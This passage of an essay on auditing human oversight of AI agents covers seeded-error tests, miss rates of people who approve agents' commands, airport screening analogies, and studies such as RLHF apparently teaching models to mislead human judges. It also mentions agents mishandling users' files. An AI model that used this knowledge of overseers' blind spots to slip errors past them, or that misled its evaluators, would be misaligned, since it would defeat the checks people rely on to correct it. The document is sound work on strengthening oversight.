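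An auditor could avoid this difficulty by checking only whether a company follows its own rules, but this would reveal little about human oversight if the rules are weak. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents it uses internally. A developer without such requirements could comply fully with its own policy and still oversee its agents poorly, much as American hospitals could satisfy their accreditors while missing most harm.

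Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators must look beyond the model, such as at whether a company's monitors cover every use of its agents and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, has been preparing to do such work itself. An audit of this kind would come much closer to examining human oversight, because people often decide how to respond.

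To find out how good those decisions are, the auditor would need a complete list of them, including the ones that caused no trouble. At OpenAI, the list would include every approval to restart a test after a security problem, not just the one on 7 July. The auditor could then have a random sample reviewed blind, like the hundred approvals in the earlier example, and check whether the people who made the decisions had the authority and time to say no.

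Decisions about alerts are easier to count. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer's staff dismissed 20,000 alerts in a year as false alarms, and an auditor re-examined a random sample of 300 and found that 15 were real. That is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%, so staff wrongly dismissed roughly 1,000 real alerts. Whether this is a good result depends on how many real alerts they caught. If they correctly acted on 2,000, they missed a third of the 3,000 real alerts. That doesn't count misbehaviour that never set off an alert, which the auditor would have to look for separately in a random sample of agents' transcripts.

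An auditor could publish these rates without revealing how the developer trains its models, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence in November would hardly apply to the rates.

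## Tests that measure overseers directly

In a seeded error test, the tester plants errors in an overseer's normal work and counts how many the overseer misses. The tester already knows where the errors are, which avoids much of the difficulty of re-examining dismissed alerts, where the auditor has to be a better judge than the staff who dismissed them.

### How to read the result

Suppose a company plants 100 dangerous requests among those an engineer approves or rejects, and the engineer catches 70. The estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 40%. If the company can tolerate a miss rate of 10%, the engineer has clearly failed. If it can tolerate 35%, it needs a larger test to tell whether the engineer passed. With 1,000 planted requests and 300 misses, the interval would run from 27% to 33%.

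The tester also needs unaltered, harmless requests, because planted errors can't reveal false alarms. If the engineer rejects 20 of 400 harmless requests, the false alarm rate is 5%, with an interval from about 3% to 8%. Someone should check those 400 beforehand, because an ordinary request may contain an unnoticed danger that the engineer would be right to reject.

Planted errors must also be harmless if the overseer misses them. For example, a planted request to delete a database should delete nothing when the engineer approves it, and a planted wrong answer about medicines must stay out of the reward signal.

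### Planted threats at airports

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that many countries require airports to use on baggage screeners. Threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. Managers track each screener's results, and anyone whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

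Covert tests go further by sending people through the checkpoint with mock weapons. In 2015 ABC News reported that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, had failed 67 of 70 such tests, a miss rate of 96% (confidence interval about 88% to 99%). The official figures are classified, but John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the tests, called the results "disappointing and troubling" in testimony to the Senate. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) said that auditors with no special training carried out the tests at eight airports, with consistent results at all of them. ABC News reported that there were dozens of airports, so some details of its report may be wrong.

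The TSA's incident record could not have revealed this. The agency was screening more than 1.8 million passengers a day, and almost none of them were trying to attack a plane. A checkpoint can therefore miss nearly every bomb and still go years without an incident. Also, a passenger who gets through with a forgotten pocket knife will probably not report it.

The 96% miss rate is for the whole checkpoint, not the screeners alone, and Roth blamed technology and procedures as well as human error. The published figures also don't include false alarms. Threat image projection, by contrast, tests only how well people read X-rays.

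Repeated tests can show whether a fix has worked. Roth's office tested checked-baggage screening in 2014 and found no improvement since its 2009 report, although the government had spent more than $550 million on that screening in between. For checkpoints, *TSA screenings fail to spot weapons most of the time, agency says* cites a CBS News report that the failure rate was about 70% two years after the 2015 tests. If the two rounds of tests were comparable, the TSA had improved but was still missing most of the planted items.

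### Early tests of people who judge AI outputs

Companies that pay people to label data have long mixed in questions whose answers they already know. Survey researchers use similar checks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) discarded 27 of 583 survey submissions because the respondents had failed simple attention checks. Such questions are good for catching people who aren't reading, but they provide little evidence of whether a careful rater can find a subtle mistake.

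*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test at OpenAI. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and kept a record of them. Other contractors, from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reasons were that people wrote shorter reviews, sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and faced some very hard bugs. However, the models more often reported bugs that didn't exist.

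The same study shows why it is risky to rely on a second person to find the first person's mistakes. Contractors who re-rated answers that a colleague had called "flawless" found serious fault with only 6% of them. When contractors re-rated such answers with the help of an AI critique that had flagged a problem, the figure was 24%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only flagged answers, but the contractors without critiques may well have missed some of the same errors as their colleagues.

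*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model's errors harder to catch. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about long passages, and gave ten students ten minutes per program to judge whether its code worked. The researchers knew which outputs were wrong. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong outputs from the model before and after RLHF.

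| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't put in less effort.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in this experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. Under those conditions, a model can earn more reward only by sounding convincing. When the researchers corrected these faults for the general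 reward model and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward. They didn't repeat the tests on people.

The figures in the table still fairly measure how those judges handled those outputs, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary training makes outputs so misleading. Either way, an overseer's miss rate depends partly on the model that makes the errors, so a company that tested its raters on last year's model should test them again on this year's.

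### How people approve an agent's commands

More recent tests concern agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe and should be approved, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they seem to review plans more carefully than single commands.

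To find out what the 97% meant, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

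Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing most of these human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had a reason to want the testers to do badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer might look more carefully at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers, but the rate in ordinary use is probably low, since users reject only 3% of all requests.

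These objections matter, but even if developers working on their own code missed only half as many dangerous commands as the testers, who missed 86%, they would still miss 43%. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but this will help only if they check the changes much more carefully than the testers did.

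Developers' own accounts are consistent with these findings. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved actions without close review. Respondents typically reported 12 months of experience with agents, so few were beginners.

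Knowing about incidents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a poor sign for companies that hope to improve oversight by circulating incident reports, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless.

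Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A company's approval counts may therefore be poor evidence that its engineers have judged an agent safe.

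People do better when they expect danger. Alex Wauters, a software blogger, made an online game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers 409,000 decisions from the game. The average player missed about a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by blocking too many safe commands, which a test without safe commands would not have shown.

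### Silent defects in finished code

Checking an agent's finished work is a different task from approving its commands, and people have more time for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

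Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results and missed the other 61%. In 79% of those misses, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. Participants did some checking beyond the automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. An incident reviewer could easily mistake this checking for diligence.

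| | Anthropic | Wauters | Dissanayake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | 1,053 paid testers | Players of an online game | 36 people with basic Python or better |
| What they checked | Commands | Commands | Finished code |
| How common the errors were | One per session | About 34% of commands | Silent defects in two of six tasks |
| Missed | 86% | About 34% | 61% |

These rates can't be ranked, because the errors, the people and the time available all differed. They do show that a company can't measure an overseer's miss rate once and quote it for every kind of work.

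### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A miss rate measured with planted errors depends on which errors are planted. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed one silent defect 75% of the time and another 8% of the time, although the researchers hadn't noticed such a difference in their pilot. A company would therefore rate the same engineers much higher if it planted only the first kind of defect than if it planted only the second.

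McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs that were more severe and harder to find than the bugs raters had caught in ordinary work. This doesn't show that the inserted bugs were too hard, because bugs that somebody has already caught are likely to be easy ones. The proper comparison would be with real bugs that nobody had caught, but nobody has a list of those.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their real work. A company can avoid part of this problem by planting errors in its own engineers' normal work. It should also report the miss rate separately for each type of error. For example, finding that engineers miss 10% of deletions and 60% of changes to access settings is more useful than a combined average, which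 depends on how many of each the tester planted.

### Rare errors and attention

People miss rare things more often than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. In breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

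*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people catch fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, and look at fewer objects before giving up. Part of the explanation is that searchers become less willing to say that a target is present. A company that measured only false alarms might therefore think its overseers were improving while they were missing more targets.

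This is a serious problem for seeded tests, because planting errors makes errors more common. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company plants another 20 per 1,000, its engineers will see 21 times as many dangerous requests. They will probably become more alert, and the test will then underestimate how much they miss in normal work. The game's players may have done better than Anthropic's testers partly for this reason, though Wauters had also warned them about the threats.

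A company can reduce the distortion by planting very few errors and pooling the results across engineers. At one planted error per 1,000 requests, an engineer who handles 200 requests a day would need 500 working days to see 100 of them. A team of 20 engineers would need 25 days. The pooled result would be more accurate, but it would describe the team's average, so it couldn't identify one bad engineer.

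Alternatively, the company could keep planting errors indefinitely, so that the test conditions become the normal ones. This may also make overseers better at catching errors. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added displays that contained a T and then pointed it out, and false alarms stayed very low. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared most often in the added displays. An engineer who is used to planted deletions may therefore be no better at noticing a change to access settings.

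Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of this remedy increased false alarms as well as catches. In simulated breast screening, inserting test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan. All these experiments involved searching pictures, which may differ from reading an agent's commands, so a company should measure the effect on its own staff before relying on the remedy.

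### Overseers who recognise the test

Engineers may learn to recognise planted errors and then be careful only when they see one. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks. One participant concluded that the questions might contain traps and checked more thoroughly from then on. As a group, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the rise, but the higher figure is probably a worse guide to how participants would behave at work.

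The extra care that follows an obvious failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that testers should spread planted errors out instead of running an annual test week.

A tester can check in advance whether planted errors stand out. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code and found that small models had difficulty. If a simple program can pick out the planted requests, for example because they all came from the same template, an engineer soon will too. The tester should also hold back some types of error. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automated check, it gave the company one set of attacks to learn from and then used a second set that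 the company had never seen. Tests of human overseers need the same precaution after any training based on earlier results.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A tester can't plant an error that nobody in the organisation could recognise. This is the hardest objection to answer, because developers most need good oversight when a model's work goes beyond what its overseers understand.

Testers can sometimes get around the lack of an answer key by damaging good work. They don't need to know the best design for a large program to know that removing its password check makes it worse. McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs partly because they wanted a method that works for open-ended tasks with no answer key. This method measures whether overseers notice the damage, but not whether they would notice that the original design was a bad idea.

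Testers can also give overseers less time or knowledge than the people who set the test. In the question task that Wen and colleagues used, readers with no time limit supplied the correct answers, while the judges had three minutes. A company could similarly test generalist raters on medical questions that specialists have settled, and measure how the miss rate rises with difficulty. If raters miss 60% of the errors on the hardest questions that specialists can answer, the company has no good reason to trust them with questions that specialists can't. A 5% miss rate would be encouraging, but the company would still be guessing how the raters would do on harder questions.

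### What reviews and tests can give each other

Incident reviews are a good source of realistic errors to plant. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a short set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. A tester could plant a harmless copy of that request and count how many engineers open the script before approving the request.

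Companies can also test raters by planting errors. OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update suggests using pairs of answers in which the more agreeable one is wrong. But a company that planted only errors from its incidents would test its overseers only on the kinds of mistake that incidents reveal. It should add errors from other sources, such as random re-checks of approved work and faults that developers find by searching their own records.

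A seeded test can supply the numbers that incident reviews lack. Suppose the engineer who missed 30% of the planted errors also caught 350 real dangerous requests last year, and six that the engineer missed became incidents. If real dangers are about as hard to spot as planted ones, the 350 were 70% of a total of about 500, and the engineer missed about 150. Six of those 150 came to light, a surfacing rate of 4%. Because the miss rate could be anywhere from 22% to 40%, the number missed could be from about 100 to 230.

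Tests can also show whether a review's recommendations work. If an engineer missed an error in an agent's long list of steps, many reviewers would recommend a clearer display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An organisation that judged the display by asking staff whether they liked it would probably have concluded that it worked.

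Before adding the new warning, the company with the open storage folder could plant 100 requests that would open a folder to outsiders, and it could plant another 100 after adding it. If engineers catch 70 of the first 100 and 85 of the second, the warning has probably helped, although the true gain could be from about 4 to 26 percentage points. The company should repeat the test two months later to see whether the gain lasted.
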